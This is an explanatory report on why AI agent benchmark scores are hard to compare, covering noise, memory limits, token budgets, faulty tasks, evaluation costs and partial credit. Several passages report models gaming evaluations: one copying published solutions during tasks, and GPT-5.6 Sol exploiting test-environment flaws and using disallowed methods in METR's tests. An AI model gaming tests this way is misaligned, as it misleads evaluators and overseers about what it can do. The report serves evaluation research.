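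- **Scoring the probability of the correct answer.** Instead of marking an answer right or wrong, the researchers measured how much probability the model gave to the correct text. This improved decisions on 90% of the benchmarks. On Minerva MATH, a set of mathematics problems, correct decisions rose from 51%, no better than a coin toss, to 90%.

The subjects dropped from MMLU differed in quality from the ones kept, so the gain from shortening it doesn't contradict the advice to use more tasks. Dropping subjects does change what the test measures, though, and a developer with 50 agentic tasks has few to spare. The third remedy was by far the most effective, but it needs a known correct text, and an agent can repair a program in many ways. Averaging over checkpoints is the easiest remedy to use with agents, and Wang's SWE-bench Verified comparison did this, but each additional checkpoint has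 to be run through the benchmark.

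## Errors that more runs do not remove

Averaging over more tasks, runs or checkpoints reduces only random error. Suppose two agents are equally good, but one runs on machines with more memory, which adds two points to its score. With the typical noise on SWE-bench Verified (a standard deviation of 1.5 points per run), an evaluator who runs each agent once will find a significant difference 16% of the time instead of the intended 5%. This false positive rate rises to 85% with ten runs of each agent and to nearly 100% with 36.

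Knowing that such an error might exist does little to help detect a one-point gain. If the error could shift the measured gap between two agents by up to 2 points in either direction, a true one-point gain could appear as a gap anywhere from −1 to 3 points, even with unlimited runs. With no true gain, the measured gap could be anywhere from −2 to 2 points. Only a measured gap above 2 points would therefore establish an improvement, and a one-point gain would produce one only if the error favoured the better agent by more than a point.

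An error that shifts both scores equally cancels in the comparison. A developer can therefore avoid many systematic errors by testing two checkpoints on the same machines, with the same scaffold and limits. Those errors remain when someone compares their own result with another company's published score. Even an identical setup can suit one agent's way of working better than the other's, and the resulting error stays in the difference.

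### Memory limits

When Anthropic set up Terminal-Bench 2.0, the set of 89 terminal tasks, its scores didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in its computing cluster, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) traces the discrepancy to how the cluster enforced limits on memory and other resources.

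Each attempt runs in a container with its own share of a machine. The software that manages containers has separate settings for how much memory it reserves in advance and how much a container can use before it is killed. Terminal-Bench lists recommended resources for each task, and Anthropic's cluster used the recommended figure for both settings. A momentary spike in memory use could therefore end an attempt that was going well. The leaderboard's provider lets containers exceed their allocation temporarily.

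Anthropic measured the effect of resource limits by running the benchmark under six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks.

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Rise in score over strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement of the specification | 5.8% | – |
| Up to three times the specification | 2.1% | About 2 points (*p* = 0.40) |
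| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points (*p* < 0.01) |

Up to three times the specification, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes, and the score hardly rose because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Above that level, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, so fewer crashes can't explain most of the rise. The agent was now succeeding with approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites.

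On the task bn-fit-modify, which involves fitting a Bayesian network, some models begin by installing the standard Python packages for data science. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and never reach the limit. Giving both kinds of model the same limit therefore does not cancel the error. A single task on this benchmark is worth 1.1 points.

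Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify the two memory settings separately. The upper setting should be high enough to prevent accidental crashes but low enough that scores at the two settings are within noise of each other. For Terminal-Bench, Anthropic considers three times the specification a reasonable upper setting. That standard is too loose for detecting a one-point improvement. A rise of about 2 points with a *p*-value of 0.40 implies a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the true effect could be zero or as large as 6 points.

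The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and varied the memory up to five times the baseline. Scores rose with each increase, by 1.54 points in total. Anthropic doesn't give a significance level. If σ² was about 0.1, run-to-run noise gives the difference a standard error of 0.94 points, so the rise is suggestive but not conclusive. It is still larger than the improvement many developers want to detect.

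As a rule of thumb, Anthropic advises readers to doubt leaderboard gaps below three points unless the setups are documented and matched. The threshold reflects a spread of just under 2 points across moderate resource settings, on top of the 1 to 2 points of ordinary sampling error. Resource settings affected scores in the same direction for several Claude models, though by different amounts, and Anthropic hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models.

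The company has also seen pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because heavier traffic slows the model's responses, but it hasn't measured this effect. Because this kind of error stays constant through one night of testing and changes by the next day, thirty-six runs in a single night would all share it. Spreading those runs over several days would partly average it out.

### A scaffold that suits one model

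Evaluators often give every model the same scaffold to make a comparison fair. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the choice of scaffold matters by running three open-weight models in three scaffolds on the same 642 software tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
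| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

GLM-5.3 leads Inkling by 4.8 points in OpenCode and by 12.5 in Pi. Kimi K3 leads GLM-5.3 in two of the scaffolds and trails it in the third. That reversal may be luck, since each model tried each task only once per scaffold, but Inkling's loss in Pi is too large to be luck.

A small part of these differences comes from an installation mismatch. Pi and OpenCode gave agents a different copy of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, from the one used in grading. In 13 attempts, the agent rebuilt part of the software with its copy of Node, and the grader then crashed. In Pi, this happened to Kimi K3 five times and to GLM-5.3 twice. If all those attempts would otherwise have passed, the mismatch changed the gap between the two models by half a point.

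### How long an agent may work

An evaluator also has to decide when to stop an agent that hasn't finished, usually after a set number of tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) measured how much this limit affects scores. Most of the team works at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

They tested three successive Claude Opus models and three successive GPT models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with up to 100 tasks each. All the models used the same scaffold, with limits of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. When an attempt grew too long for the model's context, a summary replaced the earlier steps. The agents could submit answers repeatedly. In one condition they were told whether each submission was correct, and in the other they received only an acknowledgement. Each model made five attempts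 per task in each condition.

An attempt counted as successful from its first correct submission, so one long attempt also showed whether the agent would have succeeded under any smaller limit. The next table shows how much the average score rose when the limit increased from the top of the usual published range to the new maximum.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain in points |
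|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 tasks and varied widely between models. The small gains on the two software benchmarks understate the problem, because the usual token limits span a wide range. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on these benchmarks by about 25%. Two evaluators could therefore both choose ordinary limits and still get very different scores for the same agent.

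The submission rule also had a large effect. Accepting any correct submission, not just the first, raised the average score by 10.4 points on Terminal-Bench and 14.4 on SWE-Bench Pro.

Giving two agents the same token limit still biases the comparison if one of them could make better use of more tokens. AISI found that the number of tokens a task requires grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. An older agent would have failed most of these anyway, but a newer one might have solved many of them. Suppose a limit cuts off ten tasks on a benchmark of 100, and that with more tokens an older agent would solve one of the ten and a newer agent six. The limit lowers the older agent's score by one point and the newer agent's by six, so the measured improvement is five points too small.

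AISI saw this pattern in its cybersecurity tests. It estimated the *80% time horizon*, which is how long humans take to complete tasks that a model solves 80% of the time. For the most advanced models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimate from about 2 hours to about 14. For models released over the past year, the trend in these estimates was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. In *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark on judging scientific ideas, Claude models gained most from a higher message limit, while GPT models tended to level off earlier.

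A score under a token limit correctly measures what the agent achieves with that many tokens, and a customer with a similar budget may want exactly that number. Readers make an error when they treat it as the most the agent can do. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of scores against tokens and comparing generations of models at the same token counts.

### Faulty tasks

Evaluators can raise a token limit, but they can't compensate for tests that reject correct solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks, chosen because o3 hadn't solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the audited tasks.

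In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. In one task, the agent has to improve a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so an agent fails if it solves the problem but gives its function another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features outside the description. For one task in the mathematics library SymPy, the original programmers had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests cover all three even though the description mentions only one.

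The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that a model had struggled with. It corresponds to 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16.4%. The true share could be higher, because an audit of failures will usually miss tests that are too lax.

In OpenAI's July 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation to use it.

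To see what such faults do to a comparison, suppose that a share *f* of the tasks reject every solution, and that two agents succeed at rates *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> on the remaining tasks. The measured gap is

(1 − *f*)(*p*<sub>B</sub> − *p*<sub>A</sub>)

and neither score can exceed 1 − *f*.

| Share of tasks that nobody can pass | Highest possible score | How a true one-point gain appears |
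|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.00 point |
| 16.4% | 83.6% | 0.84 points |
| 30% | 70% | 0.70 points |

Tasks that every agent always fails add no run-to-run noise. If 30% of 731 tasks are impossible, the full set is therefore as useful for detecting a difference as the 512 sound tasks alone, and the evaluator needs about 43% more runs than if all 731 were sound. The better agent still scores higher on average.

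Real faults are less uniform. The best model scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, which would be impossible if 30% of the tasks rejected every solution. Some broken tasks have the opposite fault and accept incomplete solutions. If a share *g* of the tasks accept almost anything, the score becomes *g* + (1 − *f* − *g*)*p*, and its maximum is still 1 − *f*. The human engineers considered lax tests the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, which leaves 24.7% with other faults and puts the maximum at 75.3%. The best model scored higher than that too, so it must have passed some tasks that the engineers considered unfair, perhaps by guessing what the tests required or by remembering the original solution. Models may differ in how often they do this, and the difference doesn't cancel when their scores are compared.

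Repairing the tasks confirms that many failures came from the benchmark. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. To check a rewritten instruction, they gave it to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, and kept it only if the engineer's program passed the hidden tests. The best system now solves all but four of the 642 remaining tasks (99.4%), which leaves hardly any room for a further one-point gain.

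Faults are common in other benchmarks too. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported major faults in 25.7% of the tasks. Human reviewers checked a sample of these findings and agreed fully with 73% and at least partly with 91%. Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and changed the ranking of models.

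The changes in ranking are weak evidence that the faults favoured particular models, since removing a large share of tasks at random would also reorder systems with nearly equal scores. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports that the two leading systems on SWE-bench Verified each solved 396 tasks and that six more were within 14 tasks of them. The 82 tasks that OpenAI found faulty are nearly six times that margin.

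### Remembered and copied solutions

SWE-bench tasks come from public projects, so a model may have seen both the problem and the human fix during training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task in SWE-bench Verified, varying its approach over 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks.

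GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks, worth 6.2 points, that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a setting that the task description doesn't specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it had information about the setting from a later version of the software. If another model of equal ability had never seen the solutions, running both more often would measure GPT-5.2's unfair advantage more precisely but wouldn't remove it.

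A remembered solution does count toward the narrow claim about the tasks on the list, but it misleads anyone making the wide one.

Agents can also find published solutions while they work. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model had copied such solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved. When access to the source was blocked, the model solved only 237 of these tasks. The other 114 had accounted for 15.6 points on the original benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions. Blocking access stops the copying but does not remove any solutions a model learned in training.

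### When the scoring rule decides the result

Even with sound tasks and identical setups, results depend on how a benchmark defines success. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen and Sun (2026) reran the official solutions from three benchmarks that test how well agents make software faster, using different machines. The solutions met the benchmark's own criteria in every rerun for 39 of 102 tasks on one benchmark, 11 of 140 on another and 411 of 498 on the third. The ranking of agents also depended strongly on how a benchmark converts running times into a score.

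The choice of rule had an even larger effect when the evaluation organisation METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. On some tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the test environment or used methods the task did not allow. METR (2026) calculated the horizon under three rules for handling these attempts.

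| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Under the usual rule, sampling error gives an interval whose upper end is eight times its lower end. Switching from the first rule to the last multiplies the estimate by at least 24. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest estimate puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest would put it far ahead of both.

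Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Leaving cheating attempts out removed all the data on several informative long tasks, which is why the interval became so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. More attempts would narrow the intervals but wouldn't show which rule is right.

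Models cheat at different rates, so scoring cheating by the same rule for every model doesn't remove the error. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold, and it believes the wording of prompts and instructions can affect the rate. Much smaller differences would matter when looking for a one-point improvement. If one agent passes 3% of its attempts by cheating and another passes 1%, the gap between their scores changes by two points depending on whether those attempts count as successes or failures.

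## What repetition costs when each attempt takes hours

Chance error remains even when two agents have the same machines, limits and scoring rule. At the noise level that Bjarnason and colleagues typically found on software issues, detecting a one-point difference on a fixed list of tasks takes about 17,700 attempts by each agent, which rounds up to their figure of 36 runs of 500 tasks. The total is the same however the evaluator splits the attempts between tasks and runs. That is manageable when an attempt takes minutes and costs a dollar or two, but some benchmarks now give the agent a day or more of computing on each task.

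### What one attempt costs

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, science and customer service. Their 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. At that price, the 17,700 attempts that one agent would need on one list of tasks would cost about $33,000, which many organisations could afford. But the entire leaderboard contains only slightly more attempts than that.

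Costs also vary widely around the average. When Kapoor and colleagues ran their tests, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website that collects evaluation costs, reports that one run of a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified costs between $4 and $1,600, depending on the model, the scaffold and the token limit.

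The same article gives costs for three benchmarks in which agents do machine-learning research. The agents have to run their own experiments, so each attempt occupies a graphics processor (GPU) for hours.

- MLE-bench, from OpenAI, consists of 75 data-science competitions. The agent works on each for 24 hours with one Nvidia A10 GPU. Renting the GPU for a full run costs about $2,700, and tokens for OpenAI's o1-preview bring the total to about $5,500.
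- PaperBench asks an agent to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, with 12 hours of GPU time for each. With the model o1, tokens cost about $400 per paper. A second model grades the work against 8,316 criteria for another $66 per paper, and a full evaluation costs about $9,500.
- RE-Bench, from METR, has seven research engineering tasks. Each lasts up to 8 hours on one to six H100s, a much faster GPU. The GPUs alone cost $140 to $840 per run.

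The o1 models date from 2024, so the token costs would be different today. The GPU costs would change less because they depend mostly on the time limits.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, a newer benchmark by Adamczewski and Bloom, limits spending directly. It contains 68 conjectures from the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. The agent has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check the proof. An attempt ends when the agent succeeds, spends $300 or works for 72 hours.

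The next table shows the cost of one attempt multiplied by 17,700. It assumes that every benchmark has the same attempt-level variance as SWE-bench Verified (0.11), that there is no volume discount, and that every Erdős attempt costs the full $300. Comparing two agents that cost the same would double the figures in the last column.

| Benchmark | Attempts per run | Cost per run | Cost per attempt | 17,700 attempts by one agent |
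|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard, average | – | – | $1.84 | $33,000 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 50-task version | 50 | $4–1,600 | $0.08–32 | $1,400–570,000 |
| RE-Bench, GPUs only | 7 | $140–840 | $20–120 | $350,000–2.1 million |
| MLE-bench | 75 | $5,500 | $73 | $1.3 million |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | $20,400 | $300 | $5.3 million |
| PaperBench | 20 | $9,500 | $475 | $8.4 million |

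OpenAI also offers a cheaper version of PaperBench, in which the agent writes the code but nobody runs it. That version costs about $4,200 per evaluation, so 17,700 attempts would still cost $3.7 million. All these amounts are for the narrow claim about the listed tasks. With 7 or 20 tasks, no budget could support a general claim about a one-point difference unless the two agents had almost identical strengths.

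### Whether the variance is the same on long tasks

The amounts in the last column are proportional to the variance of an attempt's score, which could be very different on these benchmarks. PaperBench gives partial credit, and partial-credit scores usually vary less than pass/fail scores. On the office tasks of Shi and colleagues, they had a standard deviation of roughly 9 points between attempts at the same task. If PaperBench scores varied as much, each agent would need about 1,270 attempts instead of 17,700, at a cost of $600,000. That is still 64 runs of the benchmark, and most groups can barely afford one.

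METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides a rough check for pass-or-fail tasks of a few hours. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even if it had a 50% chance of success on every task in the mixed third, the average variance would be only about 0.08, and each agent would need about 13,000 attempts. The true variance may be somewhat higher, because METR normally makes only six attempts per task, and an agent with a 90% success rate on a task passes all six more than half the time.

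The variance is much lower when agents fail nearly every task. In the official run of FrontierMath Erdős, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures and the other four models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra, many with larger budgets.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
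| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra failed in all 172 completed attempts at 56 of the other conjectures. Together these results imply an average variance of only about 0.015. Each agent would need about 2,300 attempts, or 34 runs, which would cost about $700,000 at $300 per attempt. The estimate is rough because the budgets and the agent's setup varied, and it would rise as agents improved and began to solve more of the problems some of the time.

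One point on this list equals about two thirds of a solved conjecture. Astra would gain about one point if it solved conjecture 548 on every attempt instead of one in three.

The further attempts brought the total to about 200 completed attempts, an average of three per conjecture, at a computing cost of more than $220,000. Even the official run went over budget, because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices and the program that tracked spending used those of an older model, which were about half as high. Attempts that reached the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom give the cost of the run as roughly $20,000, which matches 68 attempts at $300, but the actual spending implies about $37,000. They later corrected the score by excluding a solution that had cost $405.

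### How long the runs take

If each attempt takes an agent 16 hours, 17,700 attempts take about 283,000 agent-hours. With 1,000 attempts running in parallel, the evaluator needs 18 batches, which take 12 days for each agent. On tasks like those in RE-Bench, the parallel attempts would occupy between 1,000 and 6,000 H100s for the whole period.

METR's "16-hour tasks" take a human 16 hours, and METR says that when agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people. An agent four times faster would need 3 days instead of 12. On MLE-bench, much of the time may go into training models, which a faster agent can't shorten.

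METR's experience suggests that these times are optimistic. Its evaluation of one model involves about 1,000 attempts, which should take about a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks. Staff have to set up access to the model, choose a scaffold, restart attempts when the infrastructure breaks, repair tasks, and check suspicious attempts for cheating. A one-point comparison would require nearly 18 evaluations of this size for each agent. If each evaluation took one to two weeks and METR did them in sequence, the work for each agent would take four to eight months. That estimate is probably too high, since METR would have to choose the scaffold only once, but the number of suspicious attempts to check would grow with the total number of attempts.

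Kapoor and colleagues used automation to cut the time their evaluations took from weeks to hours, spreading them over hundreds of virtual machines with software they had to write themselves. But automation also makes it easy to repeat a mistake across many attempts. The same team paid for a set of customer-service attempts, then had to discard the results because the scaffold had leaked test data to the agent. An evaluator who plans thousands of attempts should therefore read the records of the first few dozen before launching the rest.

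### Why long tasks are scarce

An evaluator can buy more attempts within days, but new long tasks take months to write. In an Epoch AI podcast, the engineer Tom Adamczewski describes building MirrorCode, a benchmark in which an agent has to recreate an existing program without seeing its source code. The agent can read the program's documentation and run the original. Some attempts used hundreds of millions of tokens, or even a billion. Adamczewski was the only experienced engineer working mainly on the project, and he thinks three would have built it much faster. He guesses that AI tools doubled his own speed. Even so, models could solve many of the early tasks before the benchmark came out.

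Some long tasks also need expert graders. Adamczewski and Bloom describe First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished mathematical results. In its second round, thirty expert referees reviewed 39 solutions, with two or three referees for each. At that rate, 17,700 attempts would require at least 35,000 reviews, and there may not be enough qualified mathematicians willing to write them. Checking proofs in Lean removes this work, but it penalises an agent that finds a correct argument and fails to translate it into Lean.

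If the evaluator also wants to know how long each task takes a person, skilled people have to do it. Having three people do each of 50 16-hour tasks would take 2,400 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. At $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed in another project, that would cost $360,000. People who fail or give up would add to the cost without providing a usable time. An evaluator comparing two agents on the same tasks can skip this step, but METR's best-known measure depends on these times.

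### METR's time horizon

That measure is the 50% time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. It then has the agent attempt every task several times and fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve has the form

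*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>)

where *p* is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. With β = 1, the agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as *h*.

To locate *h*, METR needs tasks on both sides of it, some that the agent usually completes and some that it usually fails. As models improve, fewer tasks remain above *h*. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered for the best models of the time, so one or two extra successes could raise the horizon considerably.

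In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. The added tasks improved precision, lowering the upper end of the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the point estimate to 2.3 times.

| Model | 50% time horizon, new suite | 95% interval |
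|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 hours | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |

The problem returned with the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's estimate was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). METR's David Rein commented, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

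These intervals are far too wide to show a one-point improvement. If β = 1 and an agent's success rate on tasks at its horizon rises from 50% to 51%, its horizon grows by 4%. For Claude Opus 4.5, that would add 13 minutes to a horizon of 5.3 hours.

METR's intervals exaggerate the uncertainty in a direct comparison between two models. METR calculates them by resampling groups of related tasks, individual tasks and attempts, so they reflect how much the estimate might change with a new set of tasks. Two models that attempt the same tasks share much of that uncertainty. But rerunning a model on the same tasks can also change the estimate considerably. When METR reran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same tasks with different evaluation software, its horizon went from 122 minutes to 164, although METR found no significant difference in its success rates.

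METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the enlarged suite nearly saturated. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presented METR's next set of evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR has added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and found none useful. Longer tasks make it possible to measure stronger models again, but tasks that researchers have to score by hand are hard to repeat hundreds of times.

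### Tasks and models that change

Some evaluations change while they are running. Agents in the web-browsing benchmark Online Mind2Web work on real websites, and a shop may rearrange its search filters between attempts. An evaluator who finishes all of agent A's attempts before starting agent B's could mistake such a change for a difference between the agents. Alternating between the two agents avoids this, but each agent's average score then combines results from the old and new versions of the site.

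Once an unsolved problem is solved, its proof may also end up in the training data of later models. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). No model that Epoch AI had tested by then had a published knowledge cutoff later than June, so the proofs hadn't yet affected any score. For later models, Epoch AI can leave out the solved conjectures and compare all models on the other 51, each worth about two points. But those are likely to be harder on average, so present-day agents would fail nearly all of them and the results would be little help in telling which agent is better.

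The model may change too. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model with another version under the same name without announcing it. Companies that resell model access may serve versions with different numerical precision. An update to OpenAI's interface broke several scaffolds by removing a setting they relied on. When METR introduced its enlarged suite, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available. Evaluators can avoid these problems by running open-weight models on their own machines, but with a commercial model they depend on the provider to keep the same version available until the last attempt ends.

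### Who can afford it

A large developer can pay for many of these comparisons. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the cost of training a leading model at $50 million to $100 million, so $1.3 million for an agent's attempts on MLE-bench is a small addition. Developers may also pay less than list price when they run their models on their own hardware. In the Epoch AI podcast, Adamczewski argues that knowing what AI systems can do becomes more valuable as they grow more powerful, so spending on benchmarks can rise with the cost of running them. His colleague Greg Burnham suggests measuring that spending as a share of AI companies' revenue.

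That argument is convincing for the companies that earn the revenue, but outside evaluators mostly don't earn it. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses an expanded version of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard with 29,923 attempts by 54 models. Each model averages about 550 attempts across nine benchmarks, and many combinations of model and scaffold are missing because of the expense. Repeating the original leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000. On its 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, eight runs of each agent would give a minimum detectable difference of 6.6 points, even if the result were meant to apply only to those 50 tasks.

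Bjarnason and colleagues acknowledge that repeated runs are a burden for academic groups like their own, but argue that basing decisions on noise is worse in the long run. The burden is reasonable for large differences. Detecting a ten-point gain takes about 177 attempts per agent, a hundredth as many as a one-point gain, and would cost $13,000 on MLE-bench and $84,000 on PaperBench. An outside evaluator could therefore check a developer's claim of a ten-point improvement on long tasks, but could rarely check a claim of one point.

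Sharing results would save some of the cost, since laboratories, academics and auditors often pay to run the same models on the same benchmarks. If each group published the outcome of every attempt, others could pool the data, provided the scaffolds, limits and model versions matched. But the developer would still have to run most of the attempts needed to support a claim of a one-point improvement.

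## Getting more information from each attempt

An evaluator who can't run thousands of extra attempts can try to get more information from each one. An agent that works for twelve hours leaves behind commands, files and intermediate results, but most benchmarks reduce all of it to a single pass or fail. Some methods keep more of that information, and others use the computing time on only part of the task. The gains are largest when agents fail or pass nearly every task.

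### Partial credit

Many agentic tasks have several checks. Anthropic describes three ways to combine them: requiring every check to pass, requiring a weighted total to reach a threshold, or mixing the two. Partial credit is instead the share of checks that passed.

Suppose a task has ten checks and an agent passes each of them half the time. A single check has a variance of 0.25. If the checks are independent, the share passed has a tenth of that variance, 0.025. If all ten always pass or fail together, the variance is still 0.25, so the extra checks add no information. When any two checks have a correlation of *r*, the variance is 0.25 × (1 + 9*r*)/10, where 1 + 9*r* is the design effect for related tasks, applied to checks. At *r* = 0.5, ten checks leave 55% of the variance of a single check, and no number of checks would bring it below half.

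Miller's split between run-to-run noise and task-sampling noise still works for such scores and, according to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), for any score with finite variance. The only difference is that the evaluator has to estimate σ² from repeated attempts instead of using the shortcut *x*(1 − *x*).

Partial credit can shrink the improvement as well as the variance, so it doesn't always make the improvement easier to detect. The next table assumes ten independent, equally hard checks and an improvement that raises the success rate on each by the same amount. The last column compares the number of attempts needed to detect that improvement with partial credit and with a rule that all ten checks must pass.

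| Chance of passing all ten checks | Chance of passing each check | Variance, all must pass | Variance, partial credit | Attempts needed with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.0% | 0.090 | 0.001 | 95% as many |
| 50% | 93.3% | 0.250 | 0.006 | 72% as many |
| 5% | 74.1% | 0.048 | 0.019 | 18% as many |
| 1% | 63.1% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 6% as many |

For an agent that completes half its tasks, partial credit cuts the variance to one-fortieth. But a one-point gain in completed tasks raises the partial-credit score by only 0.19 points, so the evaluator still needs 72% as many attempts as with pass/fail scoring. At a 1% success rate, partial credit has higher variance than pass/fail scoring but requires far fewer attempts. Partial credit saves fewer attempts when the checks are related to each other.

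Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026) ran the best test on real agents in *Messier*, a collection of 923,158 evaluation records. They rescored the three benchmarks in the collection that stored several check results per task.

| Benchmark | Agents | Attempts that passed every check | Average share of checks passed | Rank correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarveyAI-Lab (legal work) | 5 | 0.2% | 29.3% | 0.975 |
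| TheAgentCompany (office work) | 18 | 15.1% | 34.0% | 0.986 |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 7 | 80.0% | 89.2% | 1.000 |

The choice of rule changed the scores enormously but barely affected the order of the agents. With five agents, the correlation is 0.975 when the two orders agree except for one tie. The tie here was presumably between two agents that almost never passed every check, so partial credit would have separated a pair that the strict rule couldn't. Krsteski and colleagues caution that the benchmarks have few agents, and they compared averages and rankings, not run-to-run noise.

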